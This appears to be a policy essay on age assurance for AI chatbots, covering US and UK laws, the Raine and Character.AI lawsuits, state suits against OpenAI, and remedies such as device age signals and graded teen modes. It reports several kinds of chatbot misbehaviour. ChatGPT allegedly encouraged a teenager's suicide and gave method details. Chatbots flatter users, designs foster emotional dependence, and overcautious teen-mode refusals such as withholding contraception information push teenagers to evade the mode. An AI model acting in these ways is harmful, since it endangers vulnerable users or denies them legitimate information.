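Some companies may not have to deal with age gates under a given law because it exempts their product. They then owe nothing under that law, even to minors who give their real age. According to JCOTS, several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after industry representatives won changes that included exemptions for smart speakers and video games. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have also been trying to shape other states' rules to exempt some of their key products.

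California's other law, AB 1043, changes how companies learn a user's age. As signed in October 2025, it takes effect in January 2027. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the user's birthdate or age. It then sends apps the user's age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. The law treats an app's developer as having actual knowledge of the range it receives.

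This could make it much harder for a company to avoid knowing that a user is a minor. If Nora's parents enter her real age on her phone and she later tells a chatbot app that she is 19, the signal still puts her in the 13-to-15 range, so the developer can't rely on her answer and claim it didn't know.

The same rule helps the company if the birthdate on the phone is false. Nobody has to check the birthdate, and developers must generally treat the phone's age signal as the main evidence of age, so every app on the phone could accept the false date. Developers must not ignore their own clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, but a few homework questions probably wouldn't meet that standard, and a teenager would have no reason to correct the date.

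### The UK starts from the check

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a company's liability largely doesn't depend on what it knew about a particular child. A pornography service that relies on a stated birthdate breaks the law whether or not a child lies about their age. Other services covered by the Act can conclude that children don't have access only if they use age checks that normally keep children out. Services without such checks must assess whether a significant number of children use them, so a company can't easily avoid its duties by not checking ages.

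The company doesn't have to stop every child. If a 16-year-old gets past a well-designed document check with an older cousin's passport, the company has probably met its duty as long as its checks normally keep children out. Its defense would be much weaker if it had stopped comparing users' faces with their passport photos.

Ofcom enforces these duties, and it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The fine doesn't go to the child's family, who would have to bring a separate claim for compensation. Ofcom can therefore fine a company for weak checks without deciding whether the company owes anything to a teenager who got past them.

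The Act fits chatbots less well. It covers search services, services where users can encounter content from other users, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography may fall outside it. Sanderson and Babwah Brennen (2025) write in *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* that Ofcom has confirmed that the Act applies to generative AI and chatbots, but has acknowledged that it hasn't settled how to turn the Act's duties into workable rules for them.

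Many American laws on pornography sites have a similar problem. Sanderson and Babwah Brennen explain that most of them apply only when a certain share of a site's content, typically a third, is pornographic. A chatbot writes each reply on request and has no fixed set of pages to measure, so it is unclear how to calculate that share. Its maker might therefore have no duty to check ages, even if the chatbot can write explicit stories for anyone who asks.

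The UK government's planned chatbot rules, described earlier, would close part of the gap, but its planned limit for under-16s wouldn't because it concerns social media. Until the chatbot rules take effect, British parents can't assume that every chatbot provider is legally required to check their child's age.

### What Congress and the states have done

The leading federal proposal, the GUARD Act, contradicts the third step of the argument. It would require companies to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions, which it defines as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, a company couldn't rely only on a stated birthdate or a ticked box. It could hire an outside firm to check ages but would remain liable.

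Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee limited the requirement for accounts and age checks to companion chatbots before approving the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Biometric Update describes the requirement as applying to everyone who uses an AI chatbot, but it was probably describing the earlier text. It also mentions a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human, which Newsmax says the committee removed.

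The narrower version could leave out ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents as a general assistant. JCOTS considers the distinction meaningless for policy, because people also use general chatbots for companionship and the risks come from the same technology. A company could avoid the duty by arguing that it didn't design its product as a companion, however teenagers use it.

Newsmax also reports that companies could verify ages using information the user had already given to a bank, an operating system or an app store. Somebody may simply have typed the age into a phone, so this option could allow self-declared ages again unless the final law required the operating system to check them.

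The bill had not become law by August 2026, when JCOTS wrote that Congress had passed no chatbot legislation. The House had passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and reminders to take breaks. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with the House.

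States have moved faster. JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Ten of those laws have provisions specific to minors. Most proposals resemble SB 243, with crisis procedures, reminders that the chatbot isn't human and stricter limits for minors.

JCOTS warns that some of these laws use phrases such as "reasonable efforts" without explaining them, and that several bills call for age verification without specifying a method. A company that asks only for a birthdate might argue that this is reasonable, and a state attorney general might disagree. No specialist agency can decide the question in advance, and attorneys general often have few resources for such cases.

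### How OpenAI used the rules in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed information about methods, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted them, according to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026).

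OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. In its court filing, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

OpenAI brought Adam's age into its defence by citing its terms. Gizmodo, relying on NBC News, reports that the company noted he wasn't supposed to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission. That differs from accusing him of posing as an adult, because the terms let 16-year-olds use ChatGPT if a parent agreed, and ChatGPT had no teen mode for him to avoid at the time.

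OpenAI argued that Adam had worked around its safeguards, in this case the model's refusals, although its terms told users not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", as quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. It submitted the chat logs under seal, so the public can't check its account of them.

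The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". According to Nhando, the family also alleges that OpenAI designed the referrals to be easy to bypass. The two sides agree that ChatGPT gave some warnings, but disagree about whether Adam got around a real safeguard or OpenAI provided one that hardly worked.

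OpenAI's terms may protect it less than this defence suggests. American law generally lets minors cancel most contracts, in many states even if they lied about their age. Parents who sue for their own loss may never have agreed to the terms. The terms can help OpenAI show what use it intended, but they don't determine whether the product was safe.

The Raine family relies partly on strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines call ChatGPT defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The court would first have to accept that product liability law applies to a chatbot's conversations.

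In California, misuse is a complete defence to such a claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. That is harder to prove when circumvention is common, and a company can hardly call it unforeseeable if surveys and its own tests show that teenagers regularly press a chatbot after a refusal. Evidence that minors get around safeguards can therefore increase a company's liability, even though the company may also use it in its defence.

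A partial defence is more plausible. California juries can divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. If a jury put a family's loss at $1 million and found the teenager 30% responsible, the company might pay $700,000. OpenAI's filing also mentioned Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and his statements that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The company could use such facts to argue that others contributed, or that ChatGPT made no difference, but a jury would have to decide what the facts prove.

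No ruling on these arguments has been reported. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. The family also wants the court to order age verification and parental controls, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and age prediction, so by the time of a trial the product will be very different from the one Adam used.

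### The Character.AI cases

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son Sewell's death got further in court before it ended. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

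The alleged design faults included the app's failure to confirm users' ages. This kind of claim reverses the fourth step of the argument, because the weak age gate becomes a reason to hold the company liable.

The ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Garcia would still have had to prove them at trial.

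That trial never took place. Nhando reports that Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. A settlement isn't an admission or a finding of fault, so other families have a useful early ruling from the case but no decision on what the companies owed her son.

In another case, the family of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta alleges that a character isolated her from them and that the service gave parents no way to supervise. Neither claim depends on her having lied about her age. If a product is too dangerous for a 13-year-old who gives her real birthdate, a better age gate would help only by keeping her out.

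Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). According to JCOTS, the state claims that the company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. This is still an allegation, but if a court accepted it, a teenager's false birthdate would not affect the company's liability.

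### When a weak gate becomes evidence against the company

Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived people, including parents, by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children.

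The states can pursue the deception claim without showing that OpenAI knew any particular user's age. They can argue that the company misled everyone who read its safety claims, including parents whose children never lied about their age. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings on OpenAI's app as part of a false appearance of safety, and some complaints point out that the company's safeguards are easy to get around.

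A high circumvention rate could therefore help the states. If OpenAI promised parents a protected version for teenagers while knowing that many could easily leave it, a court might find the promise misleading. The states would still have to show what OpenAI said and what it knew. The same claim would be harder to bring against a company that admitted its teen mode was easy to avoid, even if its product were just as dangerous.

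The data claim bears more directly on who is liable when a minor gets around an age gate. Florida, which sued in June, alleges that OpenAI has actual knowledge of underage use and that free ChatGPT has no age verification, according to PPC Land. OpenAI could reply that it had begun rolling out age prediction by then, although predicting an age isn't the same as verifying it. It could also argue that COPPA distinguishes between knowing that children use ChatGPT and knowing which users are children.

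TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and that OpenAI has defended its protections. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. A settlement that large gives companies a strong reason to take such claims seriously, but it doesn't show that the states would win against OpenAI.

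### When it pays not to look

If a company owes duties only to minors it knows about, it has a reason to avoid finding them. Each minor it identifies may bring new duties and reduce what it can earn from the account. Age prediction also creates records. If a company's software rates an account 70% likely to belong to a minor and the company does nothing, a lawyer may later use that score as proof that the company knew.

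The earlier example of 10 million accounts shows how different rules change this incentive. One million of the accounts belong to minors who claim to be adults. Suppose each wrongly flagged adult costs the company $1 in lost business, and each missed minor costs it $10 in expected damages if it is liable. These prices are invented, and the table ignores the cost of building the software and of protecting the minors it catches.

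| Liability rule (illustrative) | Cost with no detection | Cost if it catches 80% of minors | Cost if it catches 95% | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only for minors it has identified | $0 | $0.45 million | $1.8 million | No detection |
| Liable for every minor it misses | $10 million | $2.45 million | $2.3 million | Catch 95% |
| Not liable for missed minors once it catches 80% | $10 million | $0.45 million | $1.8 million | Catch 80% |

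Under the first rule, a company saves money by not checking whether its users are minors. A willful disregard standard weakens this incentive because a company that ignores obvious clues is also liable. The company may still have a reason to avoid collecting those clues.

The third rule is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. It gives a company that does nothing a stronger reason to start checking. Catching 80% of minors saves the company $9.55 million under the safe harbour, compared with $7.55 million if it remains liable for everyone it misses. But the safe harbour removes the legal reason to catch more, because raising the rate to 95% would cost the company another $1.35 million without reducing damages.

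Bad publicity and lawsuits with uncertain outcomes can push a company to look for minors even when a knowledge standard gives it a reason not to. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued, although no US law clearly required it. Thubron attributes several of OpenAI's safety changes to the lawsuit.

Liability depends heavily on how a safe harbour defines the minimum a company must do. Colorado's test of commercially reasonable age estimation could become stricter as software improves. A fixed list of approved methods would be more predictable, but a company could use an approved method badly, as some services in Ofcom's sample did.

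Liability also depends on whether a company's legal protection can end after it checks a user's age. In Colorado, a company that has made a reasonable estimate of a user's age still owes duties to a minor if it later learns her age or willfully disregards it. If a safe harbour protected a company permanently after one successful check, OpenAI would have no legal reason to resume age prediction on a verified account, even if the user later wrote regularly about her middle-school homework.

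## What would reduce circumvention, and what would it cost?

Companies can make a teen mode harder to leave or give teenagers less reason to leave it. Most proposals take the first approach, which also burdens adults, who have to prove their age to use a product they are entitled to. Making a chatbot safer for everyone would remove much of the reason to lie about age, but adults would lose whatever the company took out. No company seems to have published a test of any of these remedies on an AI product, so we can compare them mainly by which routes each would block.

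### What Character.AI's ban did to the incentive

A teenager who passes as an adult gains whatever the teen mode withholds. Character.AI greatly increased that gain in the autumn of 2025, announcing on 29 October that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks.

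Harmful content was only one reason for Character.AI's ban. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company mentioned questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A stricter filter wouldn't address any such effects, which helps explain why the company chose a ban instead.

Under-18s could still make images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Character.AI also gave them Stories, in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop. But a girl who had talked to one character for months could now only reread those conversations.

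Suppose, with invented scores, that a teenager rates the adult version 10 out of 10, the earlier teenage version 7, and the version without open-ended chat 2. Banning open-ended chat for teenagers raises the gain from successfully lying about age from 3 points to 8. If the company previously stopped nobody who lied, its new age check would have to stop 62.5% of attempts to bring the average gain per attempt back down to 3.

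Character.AI checks age in much the same order as ChatGPT. It built its own age-prediction model and combined it with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER reports that the company initially judged age by the type of character a user chose to talk to. Users predicted to be under 18 move to the restricted version right away. PiunikaWeb reports that adults can get back by taking a selfie or, if the selfie doesn't settle the question, by showing a government ID.

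Adults whom the software misclassifies as minors lose more on Character.AI than on ChatGPT, because open-ended chat is Character.AI's main feature. Adults who enjoy characters popular with teenagers may be especially likely to be misclassified.

### How many teenagers left?

Character.AI doesn't seem to have published how many users it moved to the restricted version, how many minors got past the check, or how many went to other apps.

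SiliconANGLE reported that about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users would leave. This forecast was probably based on how many users said they were minors. Chief executive Karandeep Anand said that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users gave an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. If so, the forecast leaves out minors who had already claimed to be adults, and counts teenagers who gave their real age as leaving even if they stayed for Stories.

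Suppose 2 million users gave an age under 18 and the other fifth of the app's minors claimed to be adults, roughly the share of British children with an adult social media profile. The app would then have 2.5 million minors, and the ban would miss 500,000 of them unless the software found them. The real share on Character.AI could be quite different. Teenagers had more reason to lie once the app stopped letting them chat.

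*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the company's enforcement as weak and says that, "anecdotally", young people still get in. It points to TikTok, where they share funny conversations and characters they have made. But a video doesn't show the account's recorded age, and some of the conversations may have taken place before the ban.

The check also reached some countries before others. On 25 November, only US accounts were being asked to verify their users' ages, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025). The ban began in the United States on 24 November before expanding elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. A before-and-after comparison of worldwide traffic would therefore mix users who faced the check with users who didn't.

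Families and their lawyers had mixed reactions to the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) quotes Matthew Bergman, who represents some of the families, as saying that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility this way. Megan Garcia called the age verification plan "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, another plaintiffs' lawyer, told Fortune that suddenly cutting off young users could hurt those who depended on the characters. Young users had less than four weeks to adjust as the time limit fell.

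### Why teenagers want the adult version

We know little about why teenagers try to leave a chatbot's teen mode, because most surveys have covered other services. In the Internet Matters survey, the usual reasons were to use social media, games and messaging, and the Australians whom Nansen and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep their accounts. Most of these teenagers wanted the ordinary product and weren't looking for anything obviously dangerous.

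*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as likely written by teenagers. The posters described using companion chatbots for comfort, to explore who they were, and to practise relationships. Some reacted to age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope, and some were afraid of face checks. Others wanted the company to limit particular content instead of removing teenagers altogether. People who post about a restriction are probably more upset by it than most users.

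Teenagers may also want information they can legally have. ITIF says many young people turn to chatbots to talk privately about LGBTQ+ identities, health and relationships, which they may not feel safe discussing in person. Nansen and colleagues argue that children have rights to information and participation as well as protection. If a teen mode refuses to explain contraception to a 16-year-old, she has a good reason to look for the adult version, and a stronger age check would only keep her from getting the answer.

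These motives call for different responses. Correcting an overcautious refusal could reduce evasion by the 16-year-old. A company would have a harder decision about a boy who wants the romantic roleplay that the teen mode exists to prevent. Asking a teenager who is afraid of face scans for more selfies might drive her away without making her any safer.

### What proving one's age costs

Age checks create records that thieves can steal. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a security incident at 5CA, an outside customer service company. The incident may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, according to Ofcom. 5CA had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

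A service that uses face scans for most people can still collect passports and driving licences from those who appeal because the software misjudged their age. Raising the challenge age would add to that collection, because more adults would need a second check. The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that the customer-service system wasn't designed for such sensitive data and that collecting less of it would have limited the damage.

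Deleting documents sooner also limits how many a thief can steal. If a company receives 1,000 a day, a thief who breaks in once could take about 7,000 if each is deleted after seven days, or 365,000 if they are kept for a year. OpenAI says Persona keeps IDs for at most seven days. OpenAI never receives the IDs, so a breach there shouldn't expose them, but users still have to trust Persona with them.

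According to its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, Discord will name every verification company it uses and work only with those whose face-scanning software runs entirely on the user's device. This should keep face scans off company servers, but it wouldn't have protected the photos at 5CA, which were of documents.

Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator say companies must follow both safety and privacy law and shouldn't treat them as a trade-off. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who objects to age verification on privacy grounds, told Transformer that no system is "even close to perfect". The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can obey both sets of laws and still require a user to send her passport to a business she has never heard of, which reduces her privacy even if nobody steals the passport data.

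Many people object to that loss. Ofcom interviewed 20 British adults, and almost all supported stricter age checks in principle, but one said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Ofcom also surveyed former users of online pornography who didn't plan to return because of concerns about proving their age, and 71% said they didn't trust the outside companies that check ages. The high figure is unsurprising in a group chosen for its concerns, and pornography is a more embarrassing subject than most chatbot use. But people also confide in chatbots, so some may be just as reluctant to link their name to an account.

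Other adults can't complete the check. Transformer cites a 2024 University of Maryland report that found 2.6 million Americans have no government ID and 34.5 million don't have an up-to-date one. Younger people and people of colour are more likely to be affected. Some could pass a face scan instead, but a 19-year-old who looks 16 and has no valid ID may have no way to prove her age. She would be stuck in ChatGPT's teen mode and lose open-ended chat on Character.AI. Ofcom recommends offering several methods, which would help her only if she could complete one of them.

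### Five remedies and what each leaves open

No remedy closes every route a teenager might use.

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves open | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated age checks | Long-term use of an account that an adult verified once | Adults who help each time | Adults who have already proved their age, and the company |
| Age signals from a device or app store | A false birthdate given to a single app | A false age on the device, or use of an adult's device | Parents who set up devices, and adults if everyone must give an age |
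| Parent-linked accounts | Leaving a parent's chosen settings unnoticed | A second account, or use without logging in | Parents, and teenagers who need privacy from them |
| A less restrictive teen mode, graded by age | Lying to get features that older teenagers could safely have | Lying to get whatever is still restricted | Teenagers harmed by the extra freedom, and minors asked to prove their age |
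| Safer behaviour for every user | Gaining anything by lying, where the protection is the same for all | Talking the model out of a restriction | Adults who wanted what the company removed |

None of these remedies stops teenagers from switching to another chatbot, and they have more reason to switch if the first one is very restrictive.

### Repeating the check

Most services in Ofcom's sample check a user's age once and store the result. Ofcom wants them to consider repeating the check on a schedule or when something suspicious happens, such as a new login. Several services told Ofcom that routine repeat checks were unnecessary or disproportionate.

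Ofcom put the typical cost of an age check at about £0.06 for pornography, social media and dating services, and found none above £0.30. At £0.06, checking 10 million adults once would cost £600,000, and checking them four times a year would cost £2.4 million. Losing customers could cost far more. If 2% of adults left each time instead of taking the check, the service would lose about 8% of them over four checks.

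Repeat checks would work best when the adult who passed the first one is no longer around. If an older brother verifies an account, gives it to a 14-year-old and leaves for university, the 14-year-old will have trouble passing the next check. Repeat checks would do little about a family account, because a parent can pass every time and hand the tablet back.

OpenAI could try a less intrusive version by continuing to run age prediction after a user has verified their age. Most adults would never face a second check, but some whose habits resemble a teenager's would have to prove their age again, perhaps several times.

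### Letting the phone report an age

A device can store a user's age and send it to apps, so the user doesn't have to prove it to each one. Lueks and colleagues distinguish this from checks that each service runs online, and from stored credentials that a user can show to different services. Discord already lets users share an age range from Apple's App Store without revealing their birthdate. A company that receives only a range has less personal data to lose in a breach.

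ITIF wants Congress to require a "child flag", which a parent could switch on when setting up a device or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults wouldn't have to do anything. California's AB 1043, by contrast, requires an age for each user at setup.

The opt-in design protects adults' privacy best, but it covers only teenagers whose parents set the flag. If parents set it for 40 of every 100 teenagers, and 10 of those 40 use another device to avoid it, 30 are covered. An app would have no reason to treat the other 70 differently from adults unless it also checked ages itself.

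Asking everyone their age would reach more teenagers but wouldn't ensure that the answers were true. Transformer points out that a child might persuade a parent to give a false age on an Apple device, and that a second phone could get around both Apple's and Google's systems. More than a quarter of parents in the Internet Matters survey had let a child get past an age check, so some might also enter a false age on a phone. One false answer would affect every app that relied on it.

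Ofcom is considering what app stores, operating systems and search engines should do, and plans to publish a report on app stores by January 2027. For now, it holds the services themselves responsible.

### How much should parents see?

Linking a teenager's account to a parent's can make it harder for the teenager to leave a teen mode without the parent noticing. It also lets the parent set limits that suit the child. ITIF prefers this to a single rule for all families because parents know how mature their children are.

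Common Sense Media is less optimistic. It supports separate versions for teenagers but says parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Common Sense Media asked how many families had linked accounts and how well OpenAI detected teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. Those figures would show how many teenagers the controls could help and how many could avoid them.

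More supervision can also give a teenager a reason to leave a supervised account. ITIF objects that the CHATBOT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2026, would lead platforms to collect logs of children's conversations. A boy who wants to ask whether he might be gay may open a second account if he thinks his father will read the first. ChatGPT's controls avoid some of this risk because parents can't read the conversations, but a teenager who is afraid of a parent may not want that parent to receive alerts either.

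### Giving 17-year-olds more than 13-year-olds

A graded teen mode would relax some restrictions as users got older. A 17-year-old might get franker answers about sex and relationships than a 13-year-old, and so have less reason to claim to be 19. A 14-year-old who lied about her age might claim to be 17 instead of an adult. She would then get answers meant for older teenagers but keep the protections that applied to all teenagers.

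The difficulty with a graded mode is checking ages below 18. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) says lower age limits are harder to enforce because minors have to prove their age and many have no government ID. Age prediction can't replace ID at sign-up, so a graded mode would probably rely on teenagers to state their own age, at least at first.

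A looser mode also protects less. In the earlier example, a teen mode that halved harm for users who stayed in it, but that 30% evaded, reduced total harm by 35%. If a graded mode cut harm by only 40% for those who stayed, evasion would have to fall below 12.5% for total harm to drop further. This assumes that evaders face the same risk as other minors and that evading doesn't change that risk. Nobody knows whether a looser mode would reduce evasion that much.

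The best restrictions to relax are therefore those that prevent little harm but give teenagers a strong reason to leave. Limits on reliable health information for older teenagers probably qualify, but a ban on characters that act as a 15-year-old's girlfriend probably doesn't, no matter how many users want one.

### Protection without an age check

Some protections could apply to everyone. If ChatGPT directs every suicidal user to a crisis service, a 15-year-old keeps that protection even if she claims to be 30, uses her mother's account or doesn't log in. In the same simple model, a universal protection that cut harm to minors by 35% would help them as much as a teen mode that 30% of them evaded and that cut harm by 50% for the rest.

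Adults may need such protections too. An age gate doesn't help a 25-year-old man who stops seeing his friends because a chatbot is always available. Jain told Fortune that Character.AI's ban left in place the design features that encourage emotional dependence, in adults as well as children. She told Bloomberg Law that the ban didn't change the company's incentives to design its products that way.

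Some protections restrict adults more than others. A crisis referral has little effect on a user who doesn't need it. Refusing all sexual or violent fiction would affect adults much more, including novelists and people who enjoy reading it. A company that removed everything unsuitable for a 13-year-old wouldn't need to check ages, but adults would lose access to that material too.

Emotional warmth is a harder case. ITIF opposes rules against sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, partly because the term is vague. It also cites a study in *Science* that found users preferred sycophantic models even when they gave bad advice. ITIF takes this as a reason not to ban something people like, but the result could also support a ban, since people may not notice that the advice is worse. Adults are generally free to choose things that are bad for them, but this is a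 weaker argument against a ban when they don't know what they are choosing.

A company could make the safer behaviour a default that users can switch off. Adults could still choose, and teenagers who never look at the settings would stay protected. But other teenagers could switch it off too. If the company required proof of age to do so, it would be running an age gate again.

A company could check ages for specific features rather than whole accounts. Suppose 10 million adults use a chatbot and 1 million of them want erotic roleplay. If the company gave everyone the same protections in other conversations and checked ages only for erotic roleplay, the other 9 million adults would never need to prove their age. A teenager who successfully lied about their age would gain that one feature but keep the protections everywhere else. OpenAI instead sorts whole accounts into teen or adult modes,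 so an adult in the teen mode who wants even one restriction lifted has to verify their age through Persona.

ITIF warns that vague legal duties to prevent harm could lead companies to remove useful material on mental health, eating disorders and sexuality, perhaps for adults as well as minors. That risk seems greater for broad bans on subjects than for narrow rules about what a chatbot must do. For example, requiring a chatbot to give a crisis number doesn't stop it from discussing depression.

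Universal protections would still depend on the model following its rules, and users could still try to prompt it to break them. But these protections would be easier to test, because researchers could send the same messages from any account without first getting the software to classify them as 13-year-olds.
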